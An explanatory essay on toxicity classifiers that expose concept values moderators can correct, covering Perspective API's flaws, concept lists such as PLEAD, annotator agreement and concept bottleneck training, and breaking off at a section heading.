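# Toxicity classifiers that give reasons moderators can correct

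## What a toxicity score leaves out

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates from a post's text how likely the post is to be abusive under some definition. It usually outputs a single number between 0 and 1, the toxicity score. News sites, forums and social networks use these classifiers because they receive more comments than their staff can read. Some classifiers also report the judgments behind the score, for instance that a post contains an insult, a threat or an attack on a group. Such a property, which people can name and judge for themselves, is called a *concept*, and the number the classifier gives it for one post is a *concept value*. In some designs, a human moderator can change a concept value, and the system then recalculates the score.

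### How a post reaches a moderator

When someone submits a comment, the platform's software sends the text to the classifier, which returns a score. The platform has already chosen a threshold, and often two. With two, the software might remove comments that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a review queue, and leave the rest up unless a reader reports them. A moderator reads the queued comment with whatever context the interface offers, then keeps or removes it. If the comment is removed, its author can usually appeal, and in the EU the platform must also give the author a statement of reasons.

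The classifier can't determine the right threshold, because a lower one puts more harmless posts in the review queue and a higher one leaves more abuse up. Small changes to the threshold matter because the volumes are so large. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta took down more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts in the second quarter of 2025 under its rule on violent and graphic content alone.

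Large language models are now used at several points in this process. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey by Google researchers, divides the work into four stages: producing labelled examples to train on, detecting abuse, reviewing flagged posts and appeals, and auditing the whole system. According to the survey, running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive, so platforms typically run small, fast classifiers on everything and keep the large models for grey areas such as sarcasm or complex harassment. A post therefore still tends to get a score from a small classifier first, even where a language model is used afterwards.

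### Perspective's definition of toxicity

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Besides the main toxicity score, Perspective offers separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Customers choose which scores to use and what happens to a comment at a given score. Many use only the main one. The worked example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*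 gives a comment a single toxicity score, 0.9 out of 1.0.

A toxicity score is harder to interpret than it looks. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions for the training data required only one of the two. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, so at least some readers stay for it.

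A toxicity score doesn't account for how common toxic comments are on a particular site. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real comment section resembles. Suppose that 0.83 were the right probability for that mixture. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as in Jigsaw's data, the probability would fall to about 20%, because the odds of 0.83 to 0.17 shrink by a factor of 19. The score also doesn't measure how severe the abuse is or what share of readers would object to it.

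Some of Perspective's errors depend on the speaker's stated identity. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test in which a sentence of plain agreement scored 3% when the speaker was "a French man" and 32% when she was "a Black woman". Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A platform that had tuned its threshold on the earlier version would have unknowingly enforced a different rule.

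Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February 2026 and offers customers no direct help with moving to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has dropped. Some of that demand is moving to general language models. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, on the support forum of the widely used forum program Discourse, users who ask about a replacement are advised to use one. If a platform prompts a language model only for a toxicity score, it will get the same kind of number, with the same gaps.

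### One post at 0.83

Take an invented comment under a local news story:

> Yesterday he told my sister that people like her are vermin and should be driven out of town. And half of you laughed.

Suppose the classifier gives the comment 0.83 and the threshold for review is 0.7, so the comment goes to the review queue. The site has separate rules against insults, threats and attacks on groups, and the moderator can't tell from the score which rule the comment may break. Nor can the moderator tell who was harmed, which could be the sister, the group she belongs to, the man who supposedly said it, or the readers accused in the last sentence. Most importantly, the score doesn't show that the moderator needs to check whether the writer endorses the abuse or is reporting it. "You're a moron, get off this site" might also score 0.83, and that comment raises none of these questions.

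Hartmann and colleagues list, among other failures, that Perspective labels counterspeech (posts that object to abuse) as hateful. Perspective scores a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the rest of the thread.

### Four kinds of explanation

A platform could show the moderator more than the score. Here are four things it might show for the same comment, all invented:

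| Kind of explanation | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "vermin" and "driven out" in colour |
| Category label | Identity attack |
| Free text | "The post compares a group to vermin and calls for its expulsion." |
| Concept values | attack on a group 0.90; dehumanising comparison 0.95; threat 0.30; quotes someone else's abuse 0.10 |

**Highlighted words** show the moderator where to look. That might be enough in this case, because anyone who looks at "vermin" will see "he told my sister" a few words earlier. Highlights save more time in a long post. Language models may be better at highlighting than at judging. Kath and colleagues describe a system called LLM-Mod that gave inconsistent final verdicts but was good at picking out the problematic segments of a text. But a moderator can't usefully disagree with a highlight, because removing it from "vermin" has no defined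 effect.

**A category label** identifies which rule the moderator should open and lets the platform send threats to one team and insults to another. The moderator can also replace a wrong label, but it is often unclear what else that correction should change. Jigsaw gave each of Perspective's attributes a one-sentence definition but, as Hartmann and colleagues note, never explained how the attributes relate to the overall toxicity score. A moderator who is sure that "identity attack" is wrong therefore can't work out what the toxicity score should have been. None of the attributes covers quotation, which is what the classifier got wrong here.

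**Free text** can convey the most information. HARE, a system Kath and colleagues discuss, has a language model write out the target group and the implied meaning before it classifies the post. A moderator can check each claim against the post and reuse the wording in a message to the post's author. But the sentence in the table reads well and misses the point. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a summary of the same survey, mentions research in which fluent writing made human moderators more willing to accept incorrect explanations. It also notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A moderator who rewrites the sentence improves the text but doesn't change the score of 0.83.

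**Concept values** split the judgment into parts that a moderator can check separately. Three of the four values in the table are defensible. The fourth, 0.10 for "quotes someone else's abuse", is plainly wrong, and the moderator can set it to 1. In a *concept bottleneck model*, this correction feeds into the result because the model first predicts the concept values and then computes its decision from them alone. If the platform merely displays the four values next to a score computed another way, editing them has no more effect on the score than rewriting the sentence.

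### Overriding a decision and correcting a concept

A moderator who disagrees with the classifier about the vermin comment could do two things. A *decision override* reverses the final decision regardless of the concept values. For example, the moderator presses "keep" and the post stays up. A *concept correction*, called an intervention in the technical literature, changes a concept value, and the system then recomputes the score and reapplies the threshold.

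A toy version makes the difference concrete. Let the classifier compute

z = −2 + 2 × (attack on a group) + 2 × (dehumanising comparison) + 1 × (threat) − 4 × (quotes someone else's abuse)

and turn z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The values in the table give z = −2 + 1.8 + 1.9 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.6, and so a score of 0.83. When the moderator sets the quotation concept to 1, the last term becomes −4, z drops to −2, and the score is 0.12. The post is now well under the threshold.

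The post stays up whether the moderator overrides the classifier or corrects it. An override adds the word "keep" to the log and leaves the four concept values and the 0.83 score unchanged, so anyone who reads it later has to guess whether the moderator noticed the quotation, thought "vermin" too mild to remove, or clicked the wrong button. After a correction, the log shows which judgment the moderator rejected.

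Moderators who can correct values still need overrides, though. Suppose the moderator had instead objected only to the threat value and changed it from 0.30 to 0. Then z would be 1.3 and the score 0.79, still above the threshold, so a moderator convinced that the comment should stay would need an override as well. Moderators also need overrides when their reason for keeping a comment isn't covered by any concept. If the comment repeats testimony from a trial, and the site allows that, all four values could be correct and the decision still wrong.

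### Who reviews posts now

All of this assumes that a human moderator reviews the queue, which is becoming less common at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a quarterly integrity report quoted in May 2025 by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that Meta would cut back on the outside firms that supply its human moderators.

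Meta gives a fuller account in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). It promises that people will still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most complex decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals against a disabled account. It also reports early test results. In one test, AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples concern scams and impersonation. These results are weak evidence about toxicity because none of them covers insults, threats or hate speech, where quotation and irony cause the most trouble.

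In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted that share to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Outlets that relayed the story disagree about when the models reached the halfway mark, with The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* giving 2025 and a Ukrainian report, Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, giving 2026. Meta said in its defence that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Insiders objected that the models removed or hid harmless posts. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, they also said that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which the company disputes.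 The same report mentions that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the records of those decisions contain only "keep" or "remove", the models don't learn from the reviewers' reasons.

The complaints had grown by November, when Meta employees spoke to the Guardian. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. They also said users found it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. Both sides could be right, because those figures are averages and Meta's statement didn't break them down by language or by rule. An overall improvement could hide a decline in, say, Turkish political satire. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded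 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Those counts don't settle the dispute either, since more takedowns doesn't necessarily mean more wrong ones, and the group may have heard about more of them.

The Google survey by Kath and colleagues also describes a narrower job for human reviewers. It discusses a proposal in which language models handle easy cases quickly and, in hard ones, give reasons to a human expert who decides. The vermin comment should then go to a person, provided that an earlier step recognises it as hard. The survey gives reason to doubt that this would happen, because in one study it covers, the same model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Much of this evidence comes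 from models now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer ones may be more consistent. The survey reviews other people's research and has no figures on how Google moderates its own services.

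## Choosing the concepts the classifier will report

In the invented example of the vermin comment, the moderator could correct the classifier's mistake only because the classifier had a concept for quoted abuse. The choice of concepts therefore determines which mistakes a moderator can correct. Researchers have published several lists of concepts, though mostly for other purposes.

### Five lists, one comment

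The easiest list of concepts to adopt is one that already has labelled data. Civil Comments, a public collection of more than 1.8 million online comments, includes ratings for toxicity and five subtypes: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses these subtypes as its concepts. The subtypes overlap heavily with Perspective's attributes.

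Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) use adjectives as concepts in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*. They started with words that researchers had used to describe hate speech and counterspeech, then worked with social scientists to extend the list to 244 adjectives, from "abusive" to "xenophobic". In their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, a language model estimates how well each adjective fits a post.

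*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) starts from a written policy, the hate speech codebook of the Alan Turing Institute in London. It splits each rule into slots, the parts that a post must contain to break the rule. The rule against dehumanisation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic (such as religion or disability) and a dehumanising comparison. Other rules replace the comparison with threatening speech or a derogatory opinion. Annotators marked the words that fill each slot in 3,535 English posts to create a dataset called PLEAD.

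The Measuring Hate Speech project, which produced *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), combines people's answers to several survey questions into one scale. Rasch models come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Applied to posts, the simplest version with a term for the reader is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ − α)))

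Here θ is the post's position on the scale, δ is how extreme a post must be before a typical reader answers yes to this question, and α is how reluctant this particular reader is to say yes. In an invented example, a post sits at θ = 1, "Is it disrespectful?" has δ = −1, and "Does it dehumanise anyone?" has δ = 1. A typical reader, with α = 0, says yes to the first question with probability 0.88 and to the second with probability 0.50. For a more reluctant reader, with α = 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. A model of this kind handles disagreement by estimating each reader's reluctance and adjusting for it.

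Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, propose describing what a post implies separately from people's attitudes towards it. An implication puts somebody in a situation or ascribes a quality or behaviour to them, and it can be negative or positive. Further fields record whether the subject is an individual or a group, whether they take part in the conversation, and whether the implication concerns the past, present or future. The attitudes cover whether the post's author believes the implication, wants it to be true, or claims responsibility for making it true. They also cover whether an ordinary person would believe it or want it to be true, and whether an expert would believe it.

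The table shows each list applied by hand, not by a model, to the vermin comment ("Yesterday he told my sister that people like her are vermin and should be driven out of town. And half of you laughed.").

| List | What it would report | Where it could record that the writer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments subtypes | Identity attack, perhaps insult and threat | Nowhere |
| Adjectives | "Dehumanizing", "hostile", "outraged", "condemning" | "Condemning", "distancing yourself" |
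| PLEAD slots | Target: "people like her"; dehumanising comparison: "are vermin" | A negative-stance slot, if some words in the post fill it |
| Survey scale | One position, computed from all the answers | Only in a question about the writer's stance |
| Toxic reasoning | People like her are vermin; they will be driven out; half the readers laughed | The author doesn't believe the first claim or want the second |

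The adjectives in the table are all defensible, but they describe different people's words. "Dehumanizing" fits the man's words and "outraged" fits the writer's, but an adjective alone doesn't show whose words it describes.

### Tying each concept to a rule

A moderator enforces rules, so every concept should have a known place in at least one of them. PLEAD's slots are designed this way. Calabrese and colleagues give the example "Artists are parasites", which contains a target and a dehumanising comparison. It doesn't break the rule on dehumanising comparisons because a profession isn't a protected characteristic, and the slots let a moderator see that this part is missing. Neither a person nor a classifier could work that out from only pairs like "Immigrants are parasites", labelled abusive, and "I love artists", labelled harmless.

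Adjectives are much harder to connect to rules. "Rough" and "incomprehensible" were among the eight adjectives that contributed most to recognising counterspeech in one of the datasets that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used, but no platform removes posts for being either. A moderator might agree that a post is rough and still not know whether it breaks a rule.

One of the adjective experiments suggests that accuracy wouldn't narrow the choice of list much. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a rival list of 321 adjectives. Only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives had a match in it, even after the team added synonyms to both lists. But a classifier trained on the rival list scored only 0.003 lower in macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1) on German offensive posts, and 0.019 lower on a set of YouTube comments.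 The team takes this as a sign that their method is robust. It also means that two lists with little in common can predict nearly equally well, so a platform has to choose between them based on what moderators can do with them.

Even a concept named after a rule can be vague. Schouten and colleagues object to defining one such term by others, as when a dataset's definition of hate speech includes insults, threats and denigrating expressions. Each of those words has several definitions, and two annotators may have different ones in mind. They propose spelling out the conditions for each term and checking them with the annotator. Someone who picks "threat" would have to confirm that the writer intends to harm a person or group. In a dataset about sexism, the question would instead refer to a woman or a group of women. A platform could ask similar questions of moderators who change a concept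 value.

### Intent, effect and highlighted words

Some definitions of abuse depend on why the author wrote the post. Schouten and colleagues cite one that counts a post as hate speech if it seeks to silence a minority. Others depend on how the post affects its readers, such as Perspective's "likely to make people leave a discussion." Schouten and colleagues argue that both are poor foundations for a concept, and that a definition should, wherever possible, depend on what the post conveys.

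They give three reasons. First, a classifier needs some model of the reader to predict an effect, and inferring an intention takes a model of the author's mind, which they doubt language models have to a sufficient degree. Second, a label such as "malicious intent" explains little, because nobody can see how the classifier arrived at it. Third, people can usually infer intentions and effects only from a post's wording and meaning, so any disagreement about them adds to disagreement about what the post means. The first reason may stop applying as language models improve. The third applies to human moderators too, and is the most important of the three for a system built around their corrections.

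Highlighted spans work poorly when the abuse doesn't depend on one offensive word. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) lists ten datasets for explainable hate speech detection, and seven of them rely mainly on spans. Marking the offensive word works for "You're an idiot". But in one example that Schouten and colleagues discuss, annotators marked only "stupidity" in a comment that also called someone a paid liberal hack. The comment would still be abusive without the marked word. When an abusive claim is made in plain words, almost every word contributes, so the highlight ends up covering the whole sentence.

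Implicit abuse is the harder test. Schouten and colleagues take an example from another dataset, in which one user says that a woman deserves to be hit in the face with a chair and a second user replies, "A brick is more effective." No word in the reply is abusive. Whether it upsets anyone depends on who reads it, and a moderator can only guess whether the second user wishes her harm or is showing off. It is easier to state that the reply implies hitting her with a brick would work better, and a moderator can confirm this by reading the thread. But the schema also has a field for whether the user wants the implication to be true, which brings back part of the question of intent. Schouten and colleagues would record the attitude that the message and its context suggest, regardless of what the user privately wanted. That question is narrower, but it may not be much easier for a moderator to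 answer when the message could be a joke.

Vecchi and colleagues give another example, the post "Dark Humour is like a job Not everyone gets it", which they read as a joke linking racial groups with unemployment. Highlighting "dark" or "job" would explain little. PLEAD has the same problem, because only words from the post can fill its slots and the post never names the group. In the toxic reasoning schema, an annotator could write down the group and the negative situation ascribed to it. Another annotator might read the sentence literally and find no implication. The schema can't determine which reading is right, but it does show that they disagree about the implication and not about, say, what counts as a protected characteristic. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Vecchi and colleagues build on, handles such posts by having people write out what each one implies, and contains about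 34,000 of these statements.

Schouten and colleagues concede that some categories unavoidably depend on intent. Their example is condescending explanations to women, where the sexist implication comes from the apparent motive rather than the explanation itself. Slurs and swear words are also a poor fit, since checking for the word is simpler than working out what it implies.

### Concepts that excuse a post

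Most concept lists describe ways to be abusive. A moderator who corrects false alarms also needs concepts that count in a post's favour, such as quotation, counterspeech, and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The Civil Comments subtypes include none of these. Garg and colleagues ask whether a model would revise its assessment if a moderator told it that a comment criticises toxic behaviour, but none of their five concepts would let the moderator tell it that.

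Quoting abuse shouldn't be enough to excuse a post, though. One of PLEAD's sample posts, "Women should be shot? Agreed!", repeats a threat and endorses it. The toy formula in the previous section would give that post a score of at most 0.27 once a moderator set "quotes someone else's abuse" to 1. PLEAD avoids this by recording the writer's stance. A post breaks a rule only if it fills all the slots for that rule and the negative-stance slot stays empty. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" contains a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion, but "It's nonsense" fills the negative-stance slot, so the post doesn't break the rule.

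The vermin comment is a harder case because its writer never says the man is wrong. The reproach is in "And half of you laughed", which a hurried annotator could take for an ordinary complaint about the readers. "He told my sister" shows whose opinion it was, but not what the writer thinks. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a slot for the person who holds an opinion, which would capture "he", but they didn't build it. They also found that their model struggled with counterspeech. People often object to abuse by insulting the abuser, and the model labelled these objections as derogatory opinions too.

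Part of the difficulty may be a lack of examples. Only 40 of PLEAD's 3,535 posts have anything in the negative-stance slot. Annotators could also mark reclaimed slurs, but Calabrese and colleagues left those posts out of their experiments because they were so rare and because their version of the policy didn't cover them. They put the share at under 0.01%, which is presumably a mistake, since it would be less than one post. A platform that wants its classifier to report these concepts will have to collect its own examples, ideally from appeals that users won.

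### How far annotators agree on individual concepts

If trained people can't agree on whether a concept applies, a moderator's correction of it is just another opinion. PLEAD has agreement figures for each slot. Three annotators from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk marked each post. They first passed a quiz on the relevant rule, and they retook it every 30 posts. Calabrese and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' selections by dividing the length of the longest sequence of words they shared by the length of the longer selection. If one person marks "are vermin" and another marks "are vermin and should be driven out of town", they share two words out of nine, or 22%. An expert also checked whether the annotations were valid, using half of those in each category.

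| Concept | Overlap between annotators | Approved by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristic | 76–82% | 95–97% |
| Target | 63–71% | 97–99% |
| Hateful person, group or event | 70% | 95% |
| Threatening speech | 57% | 98% |
| Negative stance | 54% | 94% |
| Dehumanising comparison | 51% | 96% |
| Derogatory opinion | 46% | 94% |
| Support for a hateful person, group or event | 44% | 91% |

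The ranges cover different rules. The figures for negative stance come from the 40 harmless posts just mentioned, and all the other figures come from hateful posts.

The two columns differ widely. Calabrese and colleagues trust the expert's approval more, because annotators often chose different words that were both valid. In a post claiming that homosexuality would end the family and lead to the legalisation of paedophilia, some annotators marked the first claim as the derogatory opinion and others marked the second, so their overlap was zero. But the approval rates make the concepts look easier to apply than they are. For hateful posts, annotators already knew which rule the post broke and whom it targeted, and only had to find the words. They agreed on where a threat was after learning that the post contained one, whereas a moderator has to decide whether there is a threat at all.

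The harmless posts give a better measure of how well annotators agree, because annotators could choose freely among all the slots. Their choices of slots matched with an F1 score of 81%, where 100% would mean perfect agreement, but their complete annotations, including the exact words, were identical in only 22% of cases. So people largely agree on which concepts are present but much less on where they are, which is a reason to have moderators correct a value rather than redraw a highlight. The model's F1 score for choosing slots was 63% on hateful posts but only 29% on harmless ones, far below the annotators' score. This weakness matters because moderators most need the concepts to be right on harmless posts with alarming words, though a current language model might do better than this one from 2022.

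PLEAD's posts are also harder than everyday comments. They come from an earlier project in which people wrote sentences specifically to fool a classifier, and most of the harmless ones lack only one of the slots needed to break a rule. Agreement may well be higher on everyday comments.

There is less evidence for the other lists. Garg and colleagues report how well a model predicts the Civil Comments subtypes, which may indicate where the labels are unclear, though it doesn't measure agreement between people. The F1 score was 0.98 for overall toxicity, 0.93 for sexually explicit comments, 0.84 for obscene ones and 0.76 for insults, but only 0.61 for both threats and identity attacks. Their labelling rule probably contributed to the gap, since a comment counted as toxic only if its toxicity rating was above 0.5, but as a threat if its threat rating was above zero. Still, moderators would care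 most about threats and identity attacks, and a high score for overall toxicity doesn't mean the model predicts them well.

Fifteen colleagues of the research team judged whether the five adjectives that mattered most to a prediction were relevant to it. They called 42% relevant, 30% maybe relevant and 28% irrelevant. The relevant share was 62% for counterspeech that cites facts, but only 25% for counterspeech in the form of a question. These judgments measure whether the adjectives seemed sensible, not whether two people would give "condescending" the same value for the same post. The toxic reasoning schema has no agreement figures yet, so we won't know whether people can fill in its fields consistently until Schouten and colleagues publish the annotated dataset they plan to release.

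### What a moderator can see and has time to check

People may agree on a concept in a study and still be unable to judge it in the review queue. The vermin comment doesn't specify which group "people like her" refers to, so a moderator who doesn't know her can't fill PLEAD's protected-characteristic slot from the text. Judging a reclaimed slur requires knowing something about the speaker, and the reply about the brick makes sense only when read with the comment it answers. For each concept, a platform therefore has to show moderators the evidence needed to judge it, or let them answer "can't tell".

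When the interface does show the thread, the concept also has to specify which part of the thread it describes. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues noticed that their language model confused comments with the messages they replied to. In one example, it called a comment "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" when those words fitted the earlier message.

Moderators also have little time to check adjectives. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that professional moderators at Snapchat spent an average of 18 seconds on a post. Checking 244 adjectives in that time would leave 0.07 seconds for each. An interface could show only the five or ten most important ones, but the others would still affect the score unchecked. Many of the adjectives are also near-synonyms, such as "derogatory", "degrading" and "belittling". When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues scrambled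 the values of one adjective at a time, accuracy barely changed on average, and only "insulting" stood out, on one German dataset. This suggests that correcting a single adjective would often have little effect. The list is probably longer than necessary, since accuracy on new posts levelled off at around 100 adjectives.

A single scale, as in the Measuring Hate Speech project, has the opposite drawback. In the basic Rasch model with yes-or-no questions, a post's estimated position depends only on how many of a fixed set of questions a given reader answered yes to. Changing the answer to "Is it disrespectful?" from yes to no would move the post as far as making the same change to "Does it call for violence?" That's reasonable for measuring how hateful posts are overall, but a moderator would expect those two corrections to have very different effects.

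Nine concepts might be enough for the invented news site, with its rules against insults, threats and attacks on groups: insult, threat, target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison, derogatory opinion, "the words are someone else's", "the writer rejects them" and "reclaimed slur". Six come more or less directly from PLEAD. "The words are someone else's" follows the suggestion by Calabrese and colleagues for a further slot, and "the writer rejects them" could come from PLEAD's negative stance or from the author attitudes in the toxic reasoning schema. A moderator checking all nine in 18 seconds would have two seconds for each, which is tight, although only two or three would be in doubt in most posts.

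### One reading of the policy or several

Suppose two of three moderators call "should be driven out of town" a threat. The third says it's a call for exclusion, which is ugly but doesn't threaten violence. What should the threat value be?

Schouten and colleagues adopt Röttger and colleagues' (2022) distinction between two ways to label such data. Under the *prescriptive* approach, the policy's owners define a threat in writing and expect every annotator to apply that definition. Under the *descriptive* approach, annotators give their own views and the dataset keeps the differences. The threat value would be 1 or 0 under the prescriptive approach, depending on the policy, and about 0.67 under the descriptive one.

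Both PLEAD and the Snapchat study follow the prescriptive approach. Calabrese and colleagues argued in 2024 that moderation requires it, since a platform has to make a single decision about each post. It also provides a standard for judging corrections. If the policy says that calls for expulsion are threats, a moderator who sets the threat value to 0 for such a post has made a mistake, and a supervisor can point to the sentence in the policy that proves it. The PLEAD paper notes that policies leave some room for interpretation, for instance over which comparisons are dehumanising, and recommends more detailed rules to reduce it.

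Under the descriptive approach, it's hard to say what would count as a valid correction. A value of 0.67 means that two in three people see a threat, so a moderator who changes it to 0 is replacing that figure with a personal view, not fixing an error in it. But the descriptive approach has the advantage of preserving evidence of who disagrees. This matters because people in the targeted group may read a reclaimed slur or a coded insult differently from the person who wrote the policy. People who identify as straight made 91% of PLEAD's annotations. If they systematically misread a word that gay users have reclaimed, a prescriptive dataset would record their answer as the truth.

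As a compromise, Schouten and colleagues propose fixing the category definitions but accepting that annotators hold different beliefs about the world, which instructions cannot remove. Their schema allows either treatment for some fields. For example, a platform could ask annotators what they think an expert would believe about a claim, or ask the expert.

When a concept affects removal decisions, the platform seems to need one official answer for a given sentence, because two users who post it should get the same result. It can still store each moderator's original answer next to the official one. If three moderators keep disagreeing about whether "driven out of town" is a threat, the stored answers show that the definition of a threat needs another sentence. Until someone writes it, the platform has no good grounds for calling either side's correction wrong.

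## Building a classifier whose decision runs through its concepts

The toy formula for the vermin comment turned four concept values into a score, but the values themselves were invented. A working classifier has to get them from the text, so it needs two functions:

concept values = g(text)

score = f(concept values)

The function g is usually a neural network that reads the post and gives each concept a value. The function f can be as simple as the toy formula. In a concept bottleneck model, f never receives the text, so the word "vermin" can raise the score only by raising the value of some concept.

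*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and was the first paper to study corrections to it systematically. Systems from 2009 had already used the underlying idea, recognising faces and animals by predicting attributes first, but neural networks without concepts soon became more accurate. The paper showed how to add a bottleneck to such a network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

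Correcting a concept has no effect on the decision if a network predicts the two in parallel from the text. If f receives the text along with the concept values, a correction changes the score, but f could still be using the text to infer that nobody is being quoted, so part of the mistake would remain. Koh and colleagues call this extra route from the input to the decision a side channel. Designers are often tempted to add one because it tends to improve accuracy.

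### Three ways to train the two functions

Here x is a post, c is the set of concept labels people gave it, and y is the correct decision. L_C measures the error in the concept values, L_Y measures the error in the decision, and Σ adds up the errors over all training posts.

In *independent* training, g learns to predict people's concept labels, and f learns to predict the decision from those same labels, without seeing any output from g:

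g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

In *sequential* training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

In *joint* training, both learn at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. If it is very large, the result is close to sequential training. If it is close to zero, the concept units can hold anything that helps predict the decision, and the model is an ordinary classifier with concept names attached to one of its layers.

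The choice affects how much a later correction can change the score. Suppose g is bad at recognising quotation, as toxicity classifiers tend to be. In sequential training, f would learn to give quotation a small weight, perhaps −0.5 instead of the −4 in the toy formula, because g's quotation value is a poor guide to the right decision. With the other weights unchanged, the vermin comment would score 0.88. Setting quotation to 1 would lower that only to 0.82, still above the review threshold of 0.7. The moderator's correction would therefore have the least effect on the concept that most needs correcting. Independent training avoids this because f learns from people's labels how much quotation matters. The drawback is that f relies too heavily on g's values when nobody corrects them. If g wrongly gave a real threat a quotation value of 0.8, a weight of −4 would lower z by 3.2.

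Koh and colleagues found this trade-off in images. They had one set of models grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and another identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Before any corrections, the errors were:

| Training | X-ray error (root mean square, on grades from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
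| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays. On birds it lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues then simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best. Busy moderators will correct only one or two values, so they may benefit less from independent training. They will also make mistakes, whereas the simulation assumed every correction was right.

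Joint training can produce concept values that don't match the concepts they are named after. When Koh and colleagues set λ too low in an x-ray model, this mismatch meant that replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also found that jointly trained concept values carried information about the final label beyond the concept itself, a problem known as leakage.

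Another, smaller design choice is the scale on which f receives the concept values. In the sequential and joint bird models, f received raw scores with no upper limit, so there was no obvious value to enter when marking a concept as present. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data. When they gave a joint model's f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. An independently trained f has a different problem, because it learns only from labels of 0 or 1 but must then handle values like 0.9. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a way around this, which is to draw each concept as 0 or 1 at random, according to its predicted probability, and average the resulting decisions over many draws.

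The other choice is the form of f. A weighted sum like the toy formula is the easiest to explain to a moderator, but in the x-ray experiment corrections helped less with a linear f than with a small neural network. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. The same may not hold for toxicity, but the result is a reason to test both.

### Asking a language model about each adjective

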